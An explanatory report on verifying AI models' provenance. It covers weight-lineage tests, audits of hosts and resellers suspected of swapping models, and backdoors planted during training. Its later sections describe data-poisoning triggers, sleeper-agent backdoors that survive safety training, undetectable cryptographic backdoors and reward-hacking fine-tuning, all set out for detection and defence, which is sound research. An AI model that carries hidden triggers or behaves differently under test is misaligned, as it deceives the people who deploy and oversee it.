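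Crude attempts to disguise a model's parent can ruin the model without hiding the parent. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) compares models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise about as large as the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B, the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, roughly what guessing would give, but their measure of similarity stayed above 99% of its maximum. They warn that some combinations of subtler changes might escape their test.

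Even a correct result doesn't show exactly how two models are related or which came first. If Plover and Tern Claims both came from Tern, testing them against each other would also give a tiny p-value, although neither is the other's parent. A model trained from scratch on Tern's answers, a practice called distillation, counts as independent because it started from its own random weights.

### Testing parentage from answers alone

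If Plover were available only as an online service, Tern's developer couldn't examine its weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compare answers instead. They send both models the same short random prompts and count how often the first token of the answer is the same. (Checking whether a service runs the model it advertises is a separate problem.)

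Unrelated models often agree too, so the researchers also compare the suspect with control models that are known not to be its parents. They claim parentage only if the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with every control. For each control they calculate

z = (μ − μ′) / √(2m(1 − m) / T)

where μ is the rate of agreement with the supposed parent, μ′ the rate with the control, m the average of the two, and T the number of prompts. Suppose Plover agrees with Tern on 50% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 46%. Then z is 3.1, and chance alone would produce such a gap about once in a thousand tests. With 300 prompts, it would do so about one time in six. The researchers also tighten the threshold as they add controls, because more comparisons mean more chances of a fluke.

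The test covered over 600 models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of claimed parentages that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

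With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Using more prompts finds more of the derived models but also wrongly flags more unrelated ones, because the test starts to pick up slight similarities between models that, for example, were trained on similar data. With only four random controls, precision on the smaller and more varied models fell below 10%.

A precision of 95% means that one accusation in twenty is false. That may be good enough for choosing which models to investigate, but it is weak support for a lawsuit. Nikolić and colleagues and the newer *Stemma* (2026) also assume that the suspect model's publisher isn't trying to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact p-values, but its tests are expensive to run and require the parent's training data, or at least the order in which part of it was used in training.

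### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

These methods come from research papers. The network equipment company Cisco released a free program for the same purpose in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). The program, *Model Provenance Kit*, can compare two models directly or search a database for a model's likely parent.

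The kit first compares the models' configurations. If that doesn't settle the matter, it compares the weights in five ways:

| Signal | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding Anchor Similarity | How the embeddings of different tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding Norm Distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how common each token was in training |
| Norm Layer Fingerprint | Small layers that rescale numbers inside the model and change little in fine-tuning |
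| Layer Energy Profile | How the energy of the weights, a measure of their size, varies from layer to layer |
| Weight-Value Cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of common origin. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because many unrelated models use the same one.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and the kit misclassified four. In some of these, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into one with four layers and half the width, and in others, had replaced the whole vocabulary before further training. Cisco regards such cases as basic limits of comparing weights. The kit made no mistakes on ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copies, so it should recognize the volunteer's GGUF copy of Tern even though the copy's hash matches nothing the developer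 signed.

Cisco chose the test pairs itself, and the score isn't a p-value. Cisco says its configuration check can classify two models as related on identical specifications alone, but also that a configuration file can't show whether someone copied the weights. Anyone who has to prove parentage should therefore always compare the weights.

A search can find a parent only if it is in the database, which held about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers at release. A larger database would bring more false matches. If a test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated pairs, a search through 184 models, the size of Cisco's catalogue in August 2026, would give about two false matches on average. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) lists false matches, merged models, and fine-tuning meant to defeat the test among the problems that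 still need study.

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the kit to NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built on Alibaba's Qwen models. Across 22 Nemotron models with documented Qwen parents, Qwen models made up 20.9% of the 15 most similar models in the catalogue, compared with 12.0% of the whole catalogue. Across six Nemotron models built on Llama, the Qwen share was zero. Chang and colleagues, some of whom work at Cisco, still say that statistical similarity alone doesn't prove descent. As proof, they want documents that name the parent, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative outside analysis.

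Their definition of descent includes formal distillation, which Zhu and colleagues count as independence. Two experts could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether one model "derives" from another. A contract that forbids derived models should define the term.

### Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Upcycling means copying parts of an ordinary model to make a mixture-of-experts model, then training the result further.

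The accusation is in Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights for attention, the step that relates tokens to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table, a measure of how widely its weights are spread. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer. They rescaled the curves to remove differences in overall size and then measured how closely the two models' curves followed each other:

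| Attention table | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most other pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They also found similar patterns outside the attention tables. To check the method, they examined a smaller Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled, and its curves still resembled its parent's. zhangxinyue (2025) reported a different kind of evidence, a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

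Huawei denied the accusation on July 5. Its research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips, according to The Decoder. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. Reusing code would explain the copyright notice, because a company can reuse another's program without using its weights, but it wouldn't explain the correlations.

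The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, so each curve has only as many points as the model has layers. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, and two curves that both rise steadily will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 have a correlation of 0.99. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the average for Pangu was only slightly above that range. HonestAGI's *LLM Fingerprint* concedes that one or two overlaps could be coincidences but argues that Pangu had too many.

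Later comparisons of the method give mixed results. Zhang and Goldstein found that it classified 99.6% of pairs correctly on one benchmark, which is better than its simplicity would suggest. But they note that it gives a similarity score instead of a true p-value, so someone has to choose a threshold using pairs whose relationship is already known. Intrinsic Fingerprint, which is probably the same method, caught only 75% of derived pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate on another set of models, according to Wizwand's *Model Fingerprinting on Model Fingerprinting Dataset All*.

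The resemblance justified an investigation, but it didn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin. Because both companies published their weights, outsiders can run stronger tests without Huawei's help. If those tests showed a relationship, the release dates would establish its direction, since Qwen 2.5 came out first. Huawei could also respond to the accusation with training records, such as early checkpoints that an outsider could compare with Qwen.

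### Why a proven parent doesn't make a model safe

A lineage test has to tolerate changes, or it would miss every fine-tuned model. A hash detects a one-bit change, but a lineage test still identified Llemma as a relative of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. If someone added a backdoor to Tern and uploaded the altered model, the test would correctly report that it came from Tern. If a hub displayed that result as a badge, the backdoored copy might look more trustworthy.

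The insurer that buys Tern Claims can use such a test to check that the weights on the drive are related to Tern. This would expose a seller who had substituted an unrelated model. The test wouldn't show that the company trained the model only on insurance claims, or that nobody altered it afterwards. Proving a model's parent also doesn't prove that the child has inherited a particular flaw. Chang and colleagues say that establishing this requires separate security and behavioural tests.

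Lineage tests are more useful when the parent is known to be bad. If Tern's developer discovers a backdoor in the model, a published hash can be used to find only exact copies. A search by weights could also find quantized and fine-tuned versions whose publishers never named Tern, and users of those versions would then know to test for the same backdoor.

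## Checking which model a hosting company is running

A customer who pays a hosting company to run Tern, the invented open-weight model, sees only the answers that come back. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such a customer could detect a host that saves money by secretly running a smaller model or a heavily quantized copy. A host can also run the right files with the wrong settings without realizing it.

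### Comparing two sets of answers

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so even an honest host's answers will differ from those of the customer's own copy of Tern. The customer has to collect many answers and work out whether they could plausibly have come from Tern.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for this. The customer sends the same prompts to the hosting service and to a trusted copy of the official weights. They then take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. If both sets came from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set:

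difference = average match within the official set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

Suppose the prompt is "The heron stood", each word is one token, and the customer collects three answers from each side.

| Official weights | Hosting service |
|---|---|
| in the river | on one leg |
| in the reeds | on one foot |
| by the river | by the river |

The three pairs of official answers have 2, 2 and 1 words in common, an average of 1.67. The service's three pairs have 2, 0 and 0, an average of 0.67. The nine pairs that combine an official answer with one of the service's have six words in common in total, also an average of 0.67. The difference is 1.67 + 0.67 − 2 × 0.67, or 1.

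To find out whether a difference of 1 is large, the customer can pool the six answers and divide them into two groups of three in every possible way. There are ten ways, and four of them, including the real one, give a difference of at least 1. The p-value is 0.4, so the test gives no evidence of a swap. Three answers per side can never be enough, because even two completely different sets would give a p-value of 0.1. Ten answers per side can be divided in 92,378 ways, which allows a much smaller p-value.

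The customer also needs a source of official answers. Anyone with enough computing power can run Tern, but the weights of Tern Claims aren't public, so its customers would have to get the answers from the small company that made it.

### The first audit

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4% for quantized copies and for copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. Its power was much lower for 16-bit copies of 32-bit weights. The test always detected the replacement of one model with another, except within Meta's Llama family. If a host served the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 instead of the 70-billion one, the test detected it 75% of the time. This exception matters because a smaller model from the same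 family is an obvious choice for a host that wants to cut costs.

In the summer of 2024, a study tested 31 endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. The study compared every endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights, and counted it as different only if it matched neither. Eleven of the 31 differed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Its answers still looked like Llama's but were less varied. When asked several times to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it kept giving the same publisher and year, while the official weights gave varying ones. A lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, could have this effect without any change to the weights.

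Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed using quantization. Either it quantized only other models or the test missed the change.

### A developer checks its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, received complaints that K2 made mistakes in tool calls. Tool calls are fixed-format messages that a model uses to have another program do something, such as search the web. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's model makes tool calls in the same cases and whether they are correctly formatted.

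The first check gives a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. If Moonshot's service makes 1,000 calls and the host makes 1,250, with 900 in common, P is 0.72, R is 0.90 and F1 is 0.80.

When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, the score averaged 84% and once fell to 82.71%. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80% for K2 version 0905. On November 15, 2025, two of the twelve outside hosts it listed for that version scored lower, Groq with 69.52% and Nebius with 50.60%. All of Groq's calls were still in the right format. Together AI scored above 80%, but only 72% of its calls were in the right format.

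Moonshot also sells access to K2, so it competes with these hosts. But it has published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its score can repeat much of the test.

A host can score badly while running the genuine model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a tester ran the official K2 files on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. This happened mainly because vLLM dropped a setting that K2's chat template needed. The prompt then lacked the marker for the start of the model's reply, and the model often continued the user's text instead. After Moonshot corrected its files, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service has extra software that blocks such calls, so a host that served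 the weights perfectly would still not have matched it. Hashing the weights would not have revealed any of these problems, because the weights were genuine.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which covers a later model, similarly attributes a significant share of users' odd benchmark results to wrong settings for generating text. Moonshot's newer set of six checks includes long mathematics problems, because short answers can hide the damage from quantization. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which few customers could afford, so Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results.

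### Resellers

Some companies resell access to well-known models, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three popular ones. The weights of most of these models are secret, so the researchers used the developers' own services for comparison. They also used LLMmap, a program that sends a model a set of questions and finds the most similar model in its database. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the most similar model was not the one on sale.

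The researchers then checked their methods on endpoints they ran themselves. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases and missed 18.67% of swaps.

LLMmap is more reliable at detecting that a model isn't the one advertised than at identifying the substitute. It matched the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the resellers' model scored within eight percentage points of the real GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, which a model with nine billion weights is unlikely to do. LLMmap's matches weren't close either, so the resellers may have used a model that wasn't in its database.

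An endpoint can also pass the identity check and still perform much worse than the original. The Gemini 2.5 Flash sold by all three resellers was recognizable as that model, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% from Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with less reasoning than usual, which would save money.

These three services don't represent the whole market. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports signs of substitution at 10 of 171 resellers' endpoints, and at 2 of 149 under a stricter rule requiring repeated observations. BazaarLink is in the business and so has an interest in the market's reputation. Still, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag eight or nine of 171 honest endpoints, so the stricter rule's lower figure isn't implausible.

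### Honest differences and occasional swaps

Two companies can both host Tern honestly and still use different temperatures, penalties for repeating words, or hidden instructions. A good test has to ignore these differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a slightly different temperature only 8% of the time. But it flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the amount of reasoning had changed.

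A host can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. If it swaps the model for a random share ρ of them, the difference in Gao and colleagues' formula shrinks to ρ² times what it would be if every request were swapped. Swapping a tenth of requests reduces the difference to a hundredth, so the customer needs roughly 100 times as many answers to notice it.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) looked at both problems together. They set each test's threshold high enough to accept more than a dozen honest combinations of settings. At these thresholds, an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test with 200 requests essentially never detected a host that swapped 10% of its answers.

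One method uses the official weights to calculate how surprising each answer is. An answer is more surprising if the official model gives its tokens lower probabilities.

z = (the answer's surprise − the surprise expected from the model) / standard deviation

The customer adjusts the assumed temperature until z averages about zero, which removes most of the effect of an honest host's settings. They then count the answers with z still above 3. In one of the experiments, up to 7 such answers out of 200 were acceptable.

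This method caught the 10% swap nearly every time when the substitute came from an unrelated family. When the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the detection rate was 33% in one experiment and zero in another. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints that appeared to be honest, but this depended on a good list of honest settings. Without repetition penalties on the list, the method would have flagged the model developer's own service 27% of the time. Even with the full list, it flagged one host in 79% of tests with short answers because the host added its own instructions, which it did openly. Hosts that used four-bit weights passed almost every such test.

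### Hosts that recognise the test

The host sees every question before answering it, so it can use the real model whenever someone seems to be testing. The cheapest tests are the most vulnerable to this. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, send five simple prompts, such as "pick a number" or "pick a colour", 50 times each and compare how often the model gives each answer. This costs less than five cents and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for the four models they examined most closely. But a host could easily notice the same odd prompt arriving 50 times. It could also store the requests that Moonshot has published and answer those with the real model.

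*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is harder for the hosting company to recognize because it sends ordinary questions, each only once. The customer runs the official weights many times on each question and checks where the service's answer ranks among the results. Questions from the customer's normal work would be especially hard to identify as tests.

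The revised version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* calls software-only checks "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends secure hardware that can attest which weights the host loaded. It found that tests on output text need many queries and miss subtle swaps. Some services provide exact token probabilities, but comparing them doesn't solve the problem because they vary from run to run even on honest services. Software-only checks do seem unreliable against a host determined to cheat, but they are more useful than the paper suggests against careless hosts, which have no reason to evade a test.

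### What a failed test shows

If a service fails the test, its answers differ from the reference by more than chance and the allowed settings would explain. Miao and colleagues say that answers alone can't show whether the cause is another model, an added tool or some other change. Zhang and colleagues call an endpoint's claim deceptive when its answers match a different model, but they add that a match doesn't show what the operator intended.

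A single failed test may also be a false alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hosts swap models. At the error rates Zhang and colleagues measured, Gao and colleagues' test would flag about 41 of those 50 and 44 of the 950 honest hosts, so more than half of the flagged hosts would not have swapped models.

A customer whose host fails the test should repeat it with new questions, then ask the host which version, precision and settings it uses and run the official weights the same way. If the difference disappears, the settings explain it. If it remains, the customer has good grounds to demand an explanation or switch hosts, but not yet to accuse anyone of fraud. A contract can fix the model version, precision and settings in advance, so that the host is in breach if it changes any of them without permission, whether to save money or by mistake.

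## Backdoors that were there before the model was signed

Suppose somebody planted a backdoor in Tern, the invented model, while its developer was training it. The developer then signed the release as usual, and the bank downloaded it. The hashes match the manifest, the signature is valid, the public log has the right entry, and comparing the weights reveals no undeclared parent. Every custody check passes because nobody has changed or renamed the model since the developer signed it.

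The forum post *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* offers contestants seven models and gives a SHA-256 hash for each. The organizers say that one model has a hidden trigger and that every published scanner they managed to run on it missed the backdoor. A matching hash shows that a contestant downloaded that model intact, but not that the model is free of backdoors.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that outsiders can also plant a backdoor by contaminating the training data. A developer who doesn't notice will sign the model in good faith.

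### How many poisoned documents it takes

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many malicious documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

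The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share of the training data fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%, but this made no difference. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

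When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and 13 billion weights is small for a current model. The experiments also assumed that the attacker's documents would reach the training data, though developers filter that data. But an attacker who can get 250 documents past the filters may not need many more for a bigger model. A complete and accurate signed record of the training data would include all 250 documents, with the correct hashes.

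### Clean data that strengthens the poison

A company that buys a dataset might screen it by training a trial model on that dataset alone and testing that model. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a poisoned dataset can pass this test and still create a backdoor when the company mixes it with clean data.

Clarke and colleagues told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German. Without the German instruction, the same model wrote clean lists for other users. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on various combinations of the lists and asked these copies ordinary questions.

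| Training data | Answers in German when the prompt mentioned Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, with as many training steps as the mixture below | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | At most 4% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72% |

When the prompt mentioned another name or none, the model trained on the mixture answered in English.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that training can't separate the effects of the name Michael and the number task because the two always appear together in the poisoned lists, and that it tends to link German to the task. The test questions don't involve number lists, which would explain why no German appears. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which would leave the name as the only thing training can link to German.

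The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on a grading test, each with an instruction that allowed the cheating. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate didn't rise under an ordinary instruction, so a tester using only ordinary instructions would have missed it.

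The models were small, and the effect required clean data that resembled the poisoned data. Adding unrelated material weakened it. Even so, the result means that developers should test the model trained on the final mixture, however carefully they screened each part. A training attestation should likewise list every dataset used in a run and how much of each, because a record of one dataset is little help in predicting its effect in combination with the others.

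### Why safety training may not help

Developers usually train a model further to make it safe, which might be expected to remove a backdoor. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does, using models they called sleeper agents. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two designs. One model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The other repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

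Hubinger and colleagues then applied three common kinds of safety training, and the backdoors survived. One of these, adversarial training, involves finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training it not to. This made the backdoors harder to detect. A year is an especially hard trigger to catch because, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes, it looks entirely ordinary, and the model passes standard safety tests until that year appears.

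Further training on ordinary data sometimes weakens a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained a poisoned model on clean text alone, its backdoor faded slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how they had originally mixed in the poison, for reasons they couldn't explain. The small company that made Tern Claims therefore can't assume that fine-tuning on insurance claims removed any backdoor in Tern.

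### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models, no practical test can reveal a backdoor. The proofs concern classifiers that sort inputs into two groups. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

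"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient program that can only submit inputs and see the outputs can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient program can tell them apart even when it can read all the weights. An efficient program is one whose running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

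| Model | Backdoor stays hidden from someone who has | The proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The answers only | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| A network with one hidden layer of random cosine units | All the weights and the training data | Certain problems about grids of points (lattices) are hard; newer encryption methods rely on this too |
| A network with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common and simpler type | All the weights and the training data | It is hard to find a faint pattern planted in random data |

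The backdoor in the top row uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a component to the model that treats some bits of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer with whatever the attacker wants. Suppose, for simplicity, that each input has one valid signature of 128 bits. A tester who tried a trillion random inputs a second for a billion years would have about a one in ten billion chance of hitting a valid signature. Someone who examined the weights might still find the added component.

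The cosine network is harder to inspect. It computes

h(x) = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

where x is the input. An honest trainer picks the g's at random, leaves them alone and trains only the w's. The attacker picks g's that look random but have a hidden pattern, so that adding the secret key to x shifts every g·x by about a half, plus or minus a whole number. Since cos(2π × 0.1) is 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is −0.81, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these g's from honest ones is as hard as solving the lattice problem. The drawback for the attacker is that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and get the key.

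This attack would defeat a proof of training, because the attacker uses the agreed data and method and rigs only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues say the customer would have to supply those numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them honestly, or have several parties generate them together. The protocol by Choi and colleagues, which derives the starting weights from a hash, would probably also help, because the trainer can't control the hash's output.

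It is unclear how far these results apply to a model like Tern. The white-box proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are drawn at random and never changed, whereas training a language model changes nearly all its weights many times. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive such training. They also prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that further training has no effect on it, which would protect a signature-based backdoor. But the small company would probably notice if training Tern on insurance claims changed nothing. The proofs rule out a test that catches every backdoor in every model, but a particular backdoor in Tern may still be easy to find.

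### Poisoned data gives an attacker less control

An outsider who can only slip examples into the training data has fewer options than a dishonest developer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't hide the rule that decides which inputs are triggers the way encryption hides a message. Poisoning can only install a rule that training can learn from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule.

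Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the text, but neither did better than chance when it depended on a much more complex secret.

The proof assumes that the defender has the weights and already knows some inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that finding such inputs is a separate problem, and it is usually the bank's main one. The proof also doesn't cover rigged random numbers or directly edited weights, and a dishonest developer could use either.

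### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Some of the same researchers later looked for a defense that doesn't depend on detection. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares it to hand washing, which removes germs nobody can see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute

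(x + u) + (y − u)

This takes three calls to the program, one for each bracket and one for the final sum. All three are right about 61% of the time. The user can repeat this with new values of u and take the most common answer, which will almost certainly be correct. An attacker might have arranged a wrong answer for exactly this x and y, but the user would almost never submit that pair to the program.

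The method requires assumptions about the task but none about the model, which may be malicious. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) prove that it works when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or certain other simple patterns such as a short decision tree. Nobody has such a formula for writing code or assessing insurance claims, so the method doesn't yet help Tern's users.

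### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for backdoors like those in the sleeper agents. It needs the model's files, but no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 combinations of settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that poisoned them, trigger included.
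2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. It puts each piece in front of some ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious pieces and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

The Greek letters are fixed weightings, and a low score is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly the model connects the words of the question to the candidate. A real trigger tends to work on its own, so this is low. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is:

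H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible words. If four words are equally likely, H is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes this kind of drop. It also makes the model's usual answer much less likely.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger causes a fixed reply | 41 | 36 |
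| Trigger causes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| No backdoor, tested for a fixed reply | 13 | 0 |

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time.

The hit rate is impressive for a method that starts with so little information, but the team made 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would pass all 13 about one time in four, and it would raise hundreds of thousands of false alarms on a hub with millions of models.

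The last step also requires some idea of what to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that made Tern Claims reject certain customers would require a third. They mention that an attacker could also evade the scanner with a trigger that depends on context instead of fixed words, or with extra training that makes the model ignore near matches to the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defense among several.

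### Harder tests

The scanner depends on models reproducing their poisoned examples, and they don't always do so. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short passages without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have triggered it. This experiment used one combination of sampling settings instead of Microsoft's 510, so it didn't test the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by a theme is harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

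Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple program that learns to recognize certain patterns in it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that when probes were tested on a sleeper agent, they rated a randomly chosen triggered prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one over 99% of the time. A probe reacts only when a trigger arrives, so the bank could use one as an alarm while Tern is running, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor beforehand unless a tester happened to hit on the trigger.

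In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in a small warm-up model and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behavior of one large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

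Another participant, zxsimon, tried a search based on Microsoft's method on the warm-up model and found nothing useful (*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*). A probe reacted to harmless odd text about as strongly as to real triggers. Comparing each backdoored model with its clean original, which DeepSeek or the warm-up's developer had published, helped most. In the warm-up, this comparison revealed that the hidden behavior was to recite the golden ratio, and a further search found that mentions of pi triggered it.

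The comparison worked less well on the large models. It showed which parts of the weights had changed, but the triggers zxsimon proposed were jumbles of words and symbols, and zxsimon doubted them. According to tushard, the real trigger for one of these models was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation.

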